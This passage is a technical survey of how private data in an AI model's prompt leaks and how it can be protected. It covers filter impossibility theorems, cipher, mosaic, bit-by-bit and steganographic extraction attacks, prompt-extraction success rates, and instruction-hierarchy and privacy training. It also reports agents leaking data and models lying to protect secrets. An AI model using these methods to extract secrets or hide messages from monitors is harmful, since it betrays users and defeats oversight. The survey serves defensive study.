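Testing one filter can't show that no better one exists, so several groups have tried to prove limits that hold for every filter. Each proof relies on assumptions about the filter, the model or what counts as a leak, and some of these assumptions fit the case of private data in a prompt much better than others.

### Programs whose effects no filter can predict

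Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, first consider answers that contain code. Their filter releases an output only if it belongs to a permitted set P. They assume that whether a program belongs to P depends on what it does when it runs, not on how its code is written. Rice's theorem (1953) then applies. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

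The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose an assistant writes a script that runs a computation and, if the computation finishes, emails the customer file to a stranger. A filter that could always tell whether such a script would leak the file could also tell whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every computation.

The argument fails once outputs have a maximum length, because a finite table could then, in principle, list the correct verdict for every possible output. Nobody could build that table, since 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need more than 10⁴⁵⁰ entries. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but point out that virus detection is also hard in practice.

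A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and releases every permitted one. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. If there is such an algorithm, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter could decide whether a string is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then checking whether the filter blocks it. If no such algorithm exists, every filter wrongly blocks or releases infinitely many strings, because a filter with only finitely many mistakes could be made perfect by correcting them from a list.

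It is easy to decide whether a text contains a banned run of words, so an n-gram filter can enforce such a ban perfectly, although the ban misses paraphrases. Neither paper proves that a ban on conveying Marta's diagnosis in any words is undecidable. Amer and colleagues have a result about messages that cause a recipient to do harm, but it assumes a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they stress that it is not a theorem about persuasion. Undecidability therefore matters for an agent that writes code, but it doesn't explain well why a filter misses a sentence about seizures.

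Even for code, a different kind of check can succeed. Amer and colleagues describe a monitor that watches a program while it runs and can stop each action. It can perfectly enforce a rule against emailing anyone outside the company if it sees every email before it goes out. But to enforce a rule against emailing anyone Marta's diagnosis, the monitor has to judge the text of each email, which is the original problem.

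### Any sentence can stand for another

The second theorem of Glukhov and colleagues does cover answers of limited length. It has three main assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as a cipher, to its answer.
- If an output is forbidden, so is every transformed version of it that the recipient knows how to reverse.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse.

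Under these assumptions, the set of permitted outputs, P, must be either empty or all of Σⁿ, the set of strings of up to n tokens.

To see why, suppose that P contains the sentence "The canteen opens at noon" but not "Marta has epilepsy". Let g be the transformation that swaps these two sentences and leaves every other string unchanged. The model could have composed the sentence about Marta and applied g, which would produce the one about the canteen. A recipient who knows g could recover the original, so the canteen sentence has to be forbidden too. The same argument works for every other permitted string. (The published proof matches two groups of strings of equal size, but a single pair is enough.)

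The weak point is the definition of a forbidden output. The canteen sentence counts as forbidden because some reader might decode it, whether or not the model encoded anything. It would still count as forbidden if it came from an assistant that had never received Marta's file and so couldn't leak her diagnosis. A sentence carries information about a secret only if a different secret would have made the model more or less likely to write it. The filter can't determine this from the sentence alone.

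The swap is also an unrealistic attack, because a user who could specify it would already know the forbidden sentence. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would normally need a transformation that works on unknown text, such as a cipher. The 2024 version of their paper describes an encrypted exchange with GPT-4 Turbo in which other models did not recognise the unsafe answers as harmful. The altered answers that got past Zhang and colleagues' 5-gram filter used the same principle.

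The theorem is most convincing as a limit on filters that read only the answer. A filter that also reads the question can detect a request for a cipher, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover such filters. They also describe a way around some of them. The user and the model could use Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel, so that even a filter that read every message couldn't decrypt the answer. But the filter could still block any answer it couldn't read, and most customer-service assistants could work this way without becoming much less useful.

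### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

A user can also get forbidden information without any encoding, by splitting it into harmless parts, asking for each part in a separate conversation, and putting the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt.

A filter that checks each answer separately can miss a secret that several answers reveal together. Suppose an office assistant must not reveal who is leaving the company. A colleague asks three questions on different days and learns that desk 14 will be free from June, that Jonas sits at desk 14, and that nobody is due to change desks before the autumn. A facilities team needs to give out all three facts, but together they strongly suggest that Jonas is leaving. A filter that keeps a history for each user might catch the combination, but it would miss it if three colleagues asked one question each.

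To recover a secret from its parts, the user has to know how they fit together. An assistant that can write every letter of the alphabet has, in a sense, released the parts of every secret, but the letters are useless to someone who doesn't know their order.

In the worst case, a user can extract a secret through a filter that allows only two answers, "yes" and "no". The user tells the model to convert the secret to binary and to answer "yes" if a particular digit is 1 and "no" if it is 0. At eight bits per letter, 64 such questions would spell out "epilepsy". Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter can stop this attack only by allowing a single answer. The attack works only if the model can and will follow the instructions. In 2023 the researchers expected GPT-4 to struggle with the conversion, but a model that can run code has no such difficulty. The model might still refuse,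 or an input filter might catch the request.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) automated an ordinary mosaic attack in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. A small model split multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into sub-questions, sent these to a larger model protected by input and output filters, and combined the answers. In three of four comparisons, the small model gained significantly more information about the correct answers than an automated jailbreak did. It also triggered the filters less often. On the biology questions, for example, attacks using Mistral 7B averaged 0.34 flags each, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. The information came from the larger model's weights, but the filters judged each exchange separately, and this weakness would also affect the protection of private documents.

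### Limiting what a reader can learn

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes to measure how much an attacker learns over a series of answers, instead of judging each answer as safe or unsafe. Let A be the set of conclusions that the attacker must not reach, and p(a) the attacker's initial belief in a conclusion a. After k questions, the attacker has a record h of the exchanges and a new belief p(a | h). The expected impermissible information leakage is

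I = Σ P(h) × Σ p(a | h) × log [p(a | h) / p(a)]

where the first sum covers every possible record h and the second covers only the conclusions in A. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

The factor p(a | h) in front of the logarithm gives more weight to conclusions that the attacker ends up believing. For example, a belief that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and one that rises from 0.001 to 0.009 both grow ninefold, but the first contributes 2.85 bits and the second about 0.03.

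Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, has the same formula, except that the second sum covers every conclusion. The paper rejects mutual information because it would also count answers that make the attacker confident of a permitted conclusion. For example, the provider has no reason to consider it a failure if someone looking for a dangerous recipe becomes convinced of a harmless one.

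This reasoning is less persuasive for private data. If Marta were healthy, an answer that convinced her manager that she was would still reveal something about her health. An operator could add "no condition" to the set A, and once A contains every possible conclusion, the two measures are identical.

A defence meets the paper's guarantee if k interactions leak at most ε, whatever questions the attacker asks and whatever initial beliefs they hold from an agreed set. Checking every combination of questions is impractical, so the paper proves a composition rule. If each answer leaks at most ε, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed.

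One mechanism that meets the bound is randomised response. With probability t, the system releases the model's answer, and otherwise it sends a safe string, such as an empty message. If L is the largest expected leakage from a single unprotected answer, the paper sets

t = min(ε / L, 1)

The system decides whether to send an empty message without looking at the draft, so an empty message reveals nothing, unlike a block by an ordinary filter.

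Limiting leakage this way can make an assistant far less useful. Suppose a model would recite a random four-digit PIN on request, so that L is 13.3 bits, and the operator wants to limit the leakage over 50 questions to one bit. Each answer may then leak 0.02 bits, so t is 0.0015, and the assistant answers about one question in 660. If empty messages are worthless to users, the assistant loses 99.85% of its usefulness. The operator also needs to know L, but it is the worst case over all possible questions and is very hard to calculate for a real model.

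The guarantee is also weaker than it looks because it limits only the average leakage. In the PIN example, an attacker who asks for the PIN 50 times has about a 7% chance of receiving at least one real answer, which contains the whole PIN. The average stays below one bit because the other 93% of attackers learn nothing. Differential privacy rules out such rare but complete disclosures.

A further theorem limits the usefulness of any mechanism that meets the bound. What a legitimate user learns about their own question can't exceed the sum of three quantities:

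- the leakage limit ε;
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the forbidden answer;
- the information that the response gives about permitted conclusions.

Protecting a secret therefore reduces usefulness most when the useful answer is closely related to the secret. For example, protecting Marta's diagnosis barely affects an answer about parking, but it makes an answer about why she never works nights noticeably less useful.

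### Messages that a filter can't detect

Even when a perfect filter exists, it may take far too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with limited computing power. Its proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, which are widely believed but unproven. The table lists its main results. A polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, the usual formal definition of an efficient program.

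| What the filter checks | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts, when attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All polynomial-time filters |
| Prompts, when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
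| Answers, together with their prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | All polynomial-time filters, even those that run for longer than the model |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

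Nobody knows how to skip steps or do them in parallel without the two prime numbers whose product is n. The puzzle's creator knows these primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

The proof for answers hides a message in the model's choice of words:

1. Language models normally use random bits to pick each token. A modified model instead uses bits that contain a time-lock puzzle and a message encrypted with its solution. To anyone who can't solve the puzzle, these bits look random.
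2. The resulting answer reads like one from the original model, and no efficient test can tell the two apart.
3. Someone who knows the method can work backwards from the words to the bits. If they can also solve the puzzle, they can read the message.

Ball and colleagues make the puzzle too hard for any efficient filter to solve. They define harm by the verdict of an imaginary judge with no time limit, who solves the puzzle, reads the message and declares the answer harmful.

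This definition makes the theorem a poor model of a leak, because no efficient reader could recover the secret either. A leak requires a recipient who can read what the filter can't, for example by sharing a key with the model. Ball and colleagues prove their key-based results only for prompts, but their method of hiding messages should also work for answers.

In either case, the model has to hide the message deliberately. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but it doesn't show that a company's HR assistant is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The theorem matters more to an auditor who has to certify any model a supplier might submit than to an operator who has good reason to trust a particular model.

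The gap in ability between filter and model also has practical effects. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama Guard, a small filter model, missed 34% of known jailbreak prompts in plain text. It missed 88% when the prompts were encoded with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. These figures don't measure how often a model then followed the prompts.

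All four theorems assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Such access might help because a model has to decode a hidden instruction before following it, and has to hold a secret before encoding it. In principle, a probe could read the decoded instruction or the secret from the model's internal state without solving a puzzle. Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to model weights for this kind of reason.

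Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, developed a filter of this type. It uses a linear probe to flag prompts that seem to seek private information the user shouldn't have. It also tracks how the activations drift over a conversation, partly to detect mosaic attacks. The black-box theorems don't apply to it, but that doesn't guarantee that it works. The 2024 version of the transformation paper excluded such methods because internal representations are at best a proxy for what a text conveys, and an attacker may find cases where the proxy fails. *NeuroFilter* also tracks only one conversation at a time, so it could still miss questions spread over several conversations.

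### What the theorems leave open

None of these results sets a minimum leak rate for ordinary use. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of answers, some filter blocks every forbidden answer and blocks a permitted one with a probability as small as the operator likes. The filter releases an answer only if it is on a finite list of permitted answers, which covers nearly all the permitted answers the model is likely to write. The proof doesn't provide the list, and for a general assistant it would be too long to compile. For an assistant that only answers questions about deliveries, a short list might be enough.

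A low average error rate doesn't protect against attackers, though. Suppose a fraction α of uses come from attackers, who get a forbidden answer past the filter with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ. If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker, 20% of attacks succeed and each success causes a loss of €10,000, the expected loss is at least €2 per use, however well the filter performs on everyone else.

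Glukhov and colleagues suggest limiting the assistant to a short list of approved templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]". The model picks a template, and separate software can fill in the blanks. This defeats the transformation attack in practice, because an encrypted secret is extremely unlikely to match an approved sentence. The operator can check every template in advance. The operator also has to control what goes into the blanks, because a blank that accepts free text could contain anything.

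The choice of template can still carry information. Each reply chosen from a list of N fixed answers can convey up to log₂ N bits, so with sixteen answers, four replies are enough to convey a four-digit PIN. To prevent this, the operator can choose the reply without using the secret, or restrict the questions as well. If both questions and answers come from approved lists, a lookup table can replace the model, and the operator could in theory check every sequence of questions for mosaics, though 20 approved questions already allow about ten trillion sequences of ten.

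## Secrecy instructions and training

An operator who can't restrict an assistant to approved answers can try to make the model itself withhold the secret. The simplest way is to add a few sentences to the prompt telling it to do so. A developer can also train the model to give the operator's rules priority, or to disclose information only to people who should have it. The model then withholds information as it writes, so what it withholds can depend on the recipient and the purpose of the message.

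### Telling the model to keep a secret

Operators usually put a secrecy instruction in the system prompt, either once or on both sides of the text it protects. Some repeat it after the user's message so that it comes last in the model's input.

Das and colleagues compared a single instruction with instructions on both sides of the system prompt, using the same attacks as in their filter test. The table gives the lowest and highest extraction rates across three styles of request and three collections of prompts.

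| Model | No defence | Single instruction | Instructions on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 67.3% to 99.0% | 0% to 16.5% | 0% to 5.0% |
| Falcon-3 | 53.5% to 95.2% | 1.4% to 78.7% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 68.0% to 89.4% | 64.6% to 74.5% | 19.2% to 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 45.5% to 99.2% | 0% | 0% to 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7% to 80.0% | 0% | 0% |

The same instruction stopped every extraction from GPT-4 but barely affected Gemma-2. The single-instruction results call for some caution, because for each model and collection the paper reports exactly the same rate for all three styles of request, and separate measurements would be unlikely to match exactly. An extraction also counted only if it was nearly complete, so a rate of 0% doesn't rule out partial leaks.

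Li and colleagues measured partial leaks from a GPT-4o chatbot, with and without an instruction to ignore requests for its configuration. The table shows the average share of the prompt's key terms that each attack recovered.

| Attack | What it asks the assistant | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | To state its instructions | 13.44% | 2.67% |
| RememberTheStart | To continue a text that begins like a system prompt | 24.92% | 14.81% |
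| T-GPS | To introduce itself, then revises a draft prompt repeatedly | 19.80% | 12.79% |
| PRSA | To introduce itself | 5.36% | 7.42% |
| output2prompt | To describe itself and its uses | 1.11% | 1.79% |

Secrecy instructions weakened direct requests the most. A ban on revealing the prompt gives the model little reason to refuse an ordinary question about what it can do, which may be why PRSA and output2prompt did no worse. Their small gains could easily be due to chance, since PRSA's scores in the main chatbot test had a standard deviation of 10.6 points. ExtraHerO, the researchers' own attack, lost most of the keywords it had recovered without the instruction, but its reconstructions' similarity in meaning to the real prompts fell only from 81.4% to 72.6%. Nobody had adapted any of these attacks to get around a secrecy instruction.

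By contrast, a secrecy instruction made little difference to attacks on the backdoored Gemma model or to those on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the PromptKeeper experiments. A Llama model of the same size did well in the test by Das and colleagues, so the attack and the scoring seem to matter as much as the model.

Stricter wording can stop more attacks, but it can also make an assistant refuse harmless questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instructs the model to treat any request for a confirmation or a one-word answer as an attempt to extract a password. The model must reply "ACCESS DENIED" to these requests and whenever it is unsure. Read literally, this would make a shop's assistant turn away a customer who wants to confirm an order. Emphatic wording can also strengthen the statistical traces of a secret, as it did for two models in the digit experiments.

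### The instruction hierarchy

A secrecy instruction works only if the model gives it more weight than a request to break it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave the operator's text the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. They proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the operator's above the user's and the user's above anything in a web page or tool result.

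Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state a later version of the rule formally. It has four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of rank i. Starting from the highest rank, the model computes

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer remains

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose a shop's system prompt forbids the assistant to state the refund limit. If a customer asks for a reply in Spanish, the model replies in Spanish, since it can do so without revealing the limit. It ignores a demand for the limit itself, because complying would break the shop's instruction. But the system prompt overrides the customer's request only when the two conflict. If the shop never told the assistant to keep the limit private, the model should answer a question about it.

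Wallace and colleagues taught this ranking to GPT-3.5 Turbo with several kinds of examples:

- For compatible instructions, a model split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts and placed them at different ranks. The trained model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request from the operator.
- For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.
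- For questions about the system prompt, it learned to refuse requests for the text or for secrets in it, but to answer basic ones, such as whether it could use a browser.

A model that acts as if it can't see the prompt sometimes has to give a false answer. In one training example, a user asks what the first message in the chat says, and the model replies that the user's question is the first message.

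Wallace and colleagues trained a model to prioritise system prompts over user messages, and report that its defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%. The model also protected passwords better, although its training data contained no attempts to extract them. Describing the order of priority in the system prompt worked much less well than training, and combining the two was sometimes best. However, the trained model refused more harmless questions about its prompt than the model without this training did.

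A model can apply the ranking only if the surrounding software labels each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites attacks that forge these labels to make a tool result look like higher-ranked text. The training then helps the attacker, because the model has learned to give higher-ranked text more weight.

### Training against an attacker

The examples in *The Instruction Hierarchy* were fixed before training began. *IH-Challenge* instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A second model, acting as the attacker, receives the operator's rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. It writes a message meant to make the model being trained break the rule, tests the message on that model's current version, and revises it. A short Python program then checks whether the trained model's answer broke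 the rule.

A model could earn high rewards on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. The researchers therefore added tasks in which the operator says the password isn't confidential, and they counted refusals on these tasks as failures. A model trained without them resisted slightly more attacks (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its average score for avoiding needless refusals was 83.1% instead of 95.0%.

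The full training raised the share of password attacks that GPT-5-Mini resisted from 86% to 94% on TensorTrust, a collection of attacks from an online game. When the secret was in the lower-ranked developer message, the share rose from 76% to 91%. The training also made the model somewhat less useful in general. Its answers to typical ChatGPT questions beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

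In a harder test, 127 paid workers could refine their attacks over dozens of attempts, and they shared a bounty, usually $510, for each type of task they broke. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced the 11.7% to 7.1%. Against the trained model alone, the average success rate per attempt was 0.4%, so the per-task rate is a much better guide to what a persistent person can achieve.

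Guo and colleagues then froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to improve the attacker. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed, though more slowly when a second model checked the answers. A trained model's score therefore depends partly on how much effort has gone into attacking it.

Training also made extra instructions less useful. Repeating the operator's rule after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With the trained model, the added defences improved robustness less and reduced capability more, and some made both worse.

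Using Python programs to check answers limits what the model can practise on, because a program can easily check an answer for a PIN but not for every way of conveying Marta's epilepsy. There is some evidence that the training carries over. In one test, the prompt contained the answer to a maths problem, and the model was allowed to give a student hints but not the answer. The share of attempts to get the answer that it resisted rose from 96% to 99%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) goes further, using code to produce both the preferred and the rejected answer for each training example.

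### Figures from OpenAI's system cards

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on safety tests of its two open-weight models, gives separate scores for different kinds of secrets. One test measures whether a user's message can extract the exact system prompt. The open-weight models scored 0.832 and 0.881 out of 1, and OpenAI's commercial model o4-mini scored 0.993. For protecting a password in the system message, the open-weight models scored 0.965 and 0.947, and o4-mini scored 0.982.

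OpenAI's later system cards are less specific. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no separate test for passwords or system prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of automated attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. This figure combines many kinds of instructions, so it doesn't show how well the model protects secrets.

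Even with such a high rate, a persistent attacker could succeed. If each request had an independent 0.01% chance of success, an attacker who made 5,000 requests would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Instructions hidden in documents and web pages were more successful. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks with goals such as stealing or destroying data. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

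The most relevant figures for user data come from simulated workplace tasks in email, messaging and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complex, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models sent data where it shouldn't go, with and without a prompt policy on when to ask the user for approval.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
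|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy nearly halved the rate for Luna and more than halved it for Terra, but didn't help Astra. As in *IH-Challenge*, an added instruction helped the better-behaved model less. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so 4.5% isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

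Astra's near-perfect score on the hierarchy is also weak evidence of how well it avoids accidental disclosure. In AgentCIScope, an agent running on Astra disclosed an applicant's misdemeanour in response to the coordinator's request. The coordinator wasn't trying to override any rule, so a better ranking of instructions wouldn't necessarily have helped.

### Rewarding the right disclosures

To avoid such mistakes, a model has to learn which details belong in a message. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes a way to train models to do this, based on contextual integrity. A language model generated 729 examples from a range of settings, each with a task, some details that the recipient is allowed to see and some that they aren't. The trained model first reasons about whether each detail is appropriate to share, then does the task.

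The reward has to balance the two lists. A simple version would be

R = (share of allowed details included) − (share of forbidden details included)

Suppose the HR assistant writes to Marta's manager about next month's rota. It is allowed to mention her name, team, start date and the fact that she can't work nights, but not her diagnosis or medication. A message with all four allowed details and neither forbidden one scores 1. A message that includes everything scores 0, as does an empty one, so the model can't do well by copying the whole file or by refusing.

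Lan reports that the training made every tested model better at withholding forbidden details, while task performance stayed about the same or improved. The balance between withholding and task performance depended on the reward design. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark, where leakage fell substantially. Prompting for the same kind of reasoning also lowered both the raw leakage rate and the rate adjusted for helpfulness on that benchmark.

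Such a small set of examples had an effect beyond the data it came from, which is encouraging. But a language model generated the examples, so the trained model learns that model's standard of what is proper. A company with different rules would need to state them in the prompt or create its own examples.

### When the other side is fishing for information

Some agents have to deal with people who benefit from learning their users' secrets. A tenant's agent, for example, may negotiate with a landlord who would like to know the tenant's maximum budget. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models for this situation in three steps:

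1. The agent replies to a question from the other side, using the user's private file.
2. A second model, which hasn't seen the file, plays the other side. It reads the conversation and writes down every private fact it can infer.
3. A judge compares these guesses with the file to score the leakage L, and separately scores the reply's usefulness U to the user.

Leakage is a weighted average over the private facts:

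L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of fact i the other side recovered, and wᵢ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how damaging the fact is. The reward is

R = U − 0.5L

If the tenant's budget has a weight of 3, a moving deadline 2 and the reason for moving 1, a reply that reveals only the budget has a leakage of 3/6, or 0.5. If its usefulness is 0.67, its score is 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.42. A reply that reveals none of the three but has a usefulness of only 0.33 scores 0.33. The training therefore favours some replies that leak over less useful ones that don't, and the factor of 0.5 applied to leakage determines how many.

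The table shows average leakage and usefulness in single-reply tests, with scores converted to percentages. The loyalty prompt asks the model to reason about the user's interests before it replies.

| Model | Leakage: original | Leakage: loyalty prompt | Leakage: trained | Usefulness: original | Usefulness: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
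| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 16.3% | – | 65.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 12.5% | – | 65.8% | – |

The prompt roughly halved Llama's leakage, had almost no effect on Marin's, and slightly increased Claude Opus 4.8's. Training reduced leakage in all three small models and also made them more useful. An earlier training method, which Huang and colleagues reproduced on Qwen3-4B, cut leakage to 29.2% but also lowered usefulness to 38.7%.

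Leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher when the researchers trained a model by scoring replies directly against the list of secrets instead of having a model infer the facts. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, an opponent not used in training, Qwen3-4B kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage and Llama kept 82.5%.

The leak results were weaker on PrincipalBench, an outside benchmark. The trained Qwen3-4B harmed its user's interests in 12.0% of cases, down from 41.7%, but its leak rate fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%. Most of the remaining leaks in the researchers' own tests came from overexplaining, when the agent made a legitimate request and added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

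An agent could also protect a secret by lying. In samples of 500 replies per model, at most 3.1% of each model's replies contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

### Deciding who may know

These methods can make distinctions that a string filter can't, such as giving Marta's diagnosis to the HR officer who arranges adjustments but not to her manager. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tests a simple case, in which the assistant may release confidential information only to a user who provides a password.

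But the model can identify the recipient only from its context, and the recipient writes part of that context. If the manager types that she is the adjustments officer, the assistant has to judge whether that is true. The operator can have the login system write the user's verified role into the system message, which the model should trust over the user's claims under the hierarchy.

Even with the right role in place, training doesn't put an upper limit on leakage. It makes disclosure less likely for requests similar to those in the training data, and tests only estimate the average leak rate over the requests they include. That average can be low even if one particular phrasing works nearly every time. The trained attacker in *IH-Challenge* became more successful against an unchanged model, so a good earlier score doesn't limit what a new request can extract.

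## Limiting what the secret can influence

An operator can put an upper limit on leakage by restricting how far a secret shifts the model's word choices, or by not giving the model the secret at all. Training sets no such limit. If an agent has to read the secret to do its job, software outside the model can still control where the agent sends it.

### A limit on what one answer can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any answer can change when the protected data changes. Take two contexts, c and c′, that differ only in the protected data. A system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

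P(answer in S | c) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S | c′) + δ

and the same holds with c and c′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Setting δ to zero gives pure differential privacy, in which the limit holds even for very unlikely answers.

Suppose a context contains one of five equally likely values, and a system with pure differential privacy guarantees ε = 1 between any two of them. No answer can then be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely under one value as under another. An observer learns most from an answer that is 2.72 times as likely under one value as under each of the other four. Their confidence in that value becomes

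e / (e + 4) ≈ 0.40

Confidence can therefore rise from 20% to about 40% and no further, whatever the observer asked.

The limit loosens with each further answer because the evidence accumulates. Over three answers, the total ε can reach 3, which raises the cap to 83%. Over twenty, it can reach 20, which raises the cap above 99.999999% and leaves almost no protection. These are worst cases, and a typical answer reveals less. To keep the total at 1 over twenty answers, the operator would have to limit each answer to an ε of 0.05, and the secret could then hardly affect any of them.

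The cap also depends on which contexts the guarantee compares. Some methods compare a context that contains the secret with one that doesn't. If ε = 1 in that comparison, an answer can be up to e² times as likely under one secret as under another, which raises the cap in the example from 40% to 65%.

### Mixing predictions made with and without the secret

*DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of limit to every token a model writes, mainly to paraphrase documents without revealing the personal details in them.

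1. A tagger, such as a named-entity recogniser, labels the sensitive tokens and sorts them into groups, for example names, dates and case numbers.
2. The model predicts the next token from a public version of the document, in which underscores replace every sensitive token. Call this prediction p_pub.
3. For each group i, the model makes another prediction, pᵢ, from a version that reveals only that group.
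4. The software mixes each pᵢ with p_pub, giving pᵢ as much weight as the group's budget allows.
5. The software averages the mixtures, samples a token from the result, adds it to the text and returns to step 2.

The key line of the algorithm is the choice of weight in step 4:

λᵢ = the largest λ from 0 to 1 for which D(λpᵢ + (1 − λ)p_pub ‖ p_pub) ≤ αβᵢ

Here αβᵢ is the budget, and D is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The researchers use order α = 2, for which

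D(P ‖ Q) = log Σ P(x)² / Q(x)

The software calculates the divergence in both directions and uses the larger value. The divergence never falls as λ increases, so the software can find the right weight by repeatedly halving the range.

Suppose the HR assistant is paraphrasing Marta's note, and her diagnosis is the only sensitive group. The model gives "epilepsy" a 90% chance of being the next word when the diagnosis is visible and a 2% chance when it is hidden. For simplicity, this example treats all other words as one. A budget of 0.10 allows a weight of about 0.05, which makes the final probability of "epilepsy" 6.5%. With a budget of 0.01, it is 3.4%.

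The method needs m + 1 forward passes per token for m groups, or nine passes for the eight groups in the main test. These can run in parallel, so the delay may be close to that of a single pass, but the total computation still grows about ninefold. Like PromptKeeper, the method needs token probabilities, which many rented models don't provide.

Thareja and colleagues tested the method with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 100 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had labelled the personal details. The attacker had the model's weights and the whole document except one group of details, and chose among five candidates for that group. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

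The comparison included two older methods. DP-Decoding mixes the model's prediction with one that makes every token equally likely, and DP-Prompt limits the range of the logits before sampling. The table gives each method's attack success rate and its perplexity on the original document, where lower perplexity is better.

| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 62.7% |
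| Scrubbing the labelled details, then paraphrasing | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Decoding, most private setting | 14.15 | 15.7% |
| DP-Decoding, least private setting | 3.96 | 66.0% |
| DP-Prompt, more random sampling | 8.44 | 28.7% |
| DP-Prompt, less random sampling | 4.26 | 56.7% |
| DP-Fusion, budget 0.01 | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, budget 0.10 | 1.43 | 29.3% |

DP-Fusion produced far better text than the older methods at a similar level of protection, because the older methods distort every word, sensitive or not. Its advantage over plain scrubbing is very small. The 1.7-point difference in attack success at the lower budget is about five of 300 attacks, and at the higher budget DP-Fusion reversed only about 8% of the increase in perplexity that scrubbing caused.

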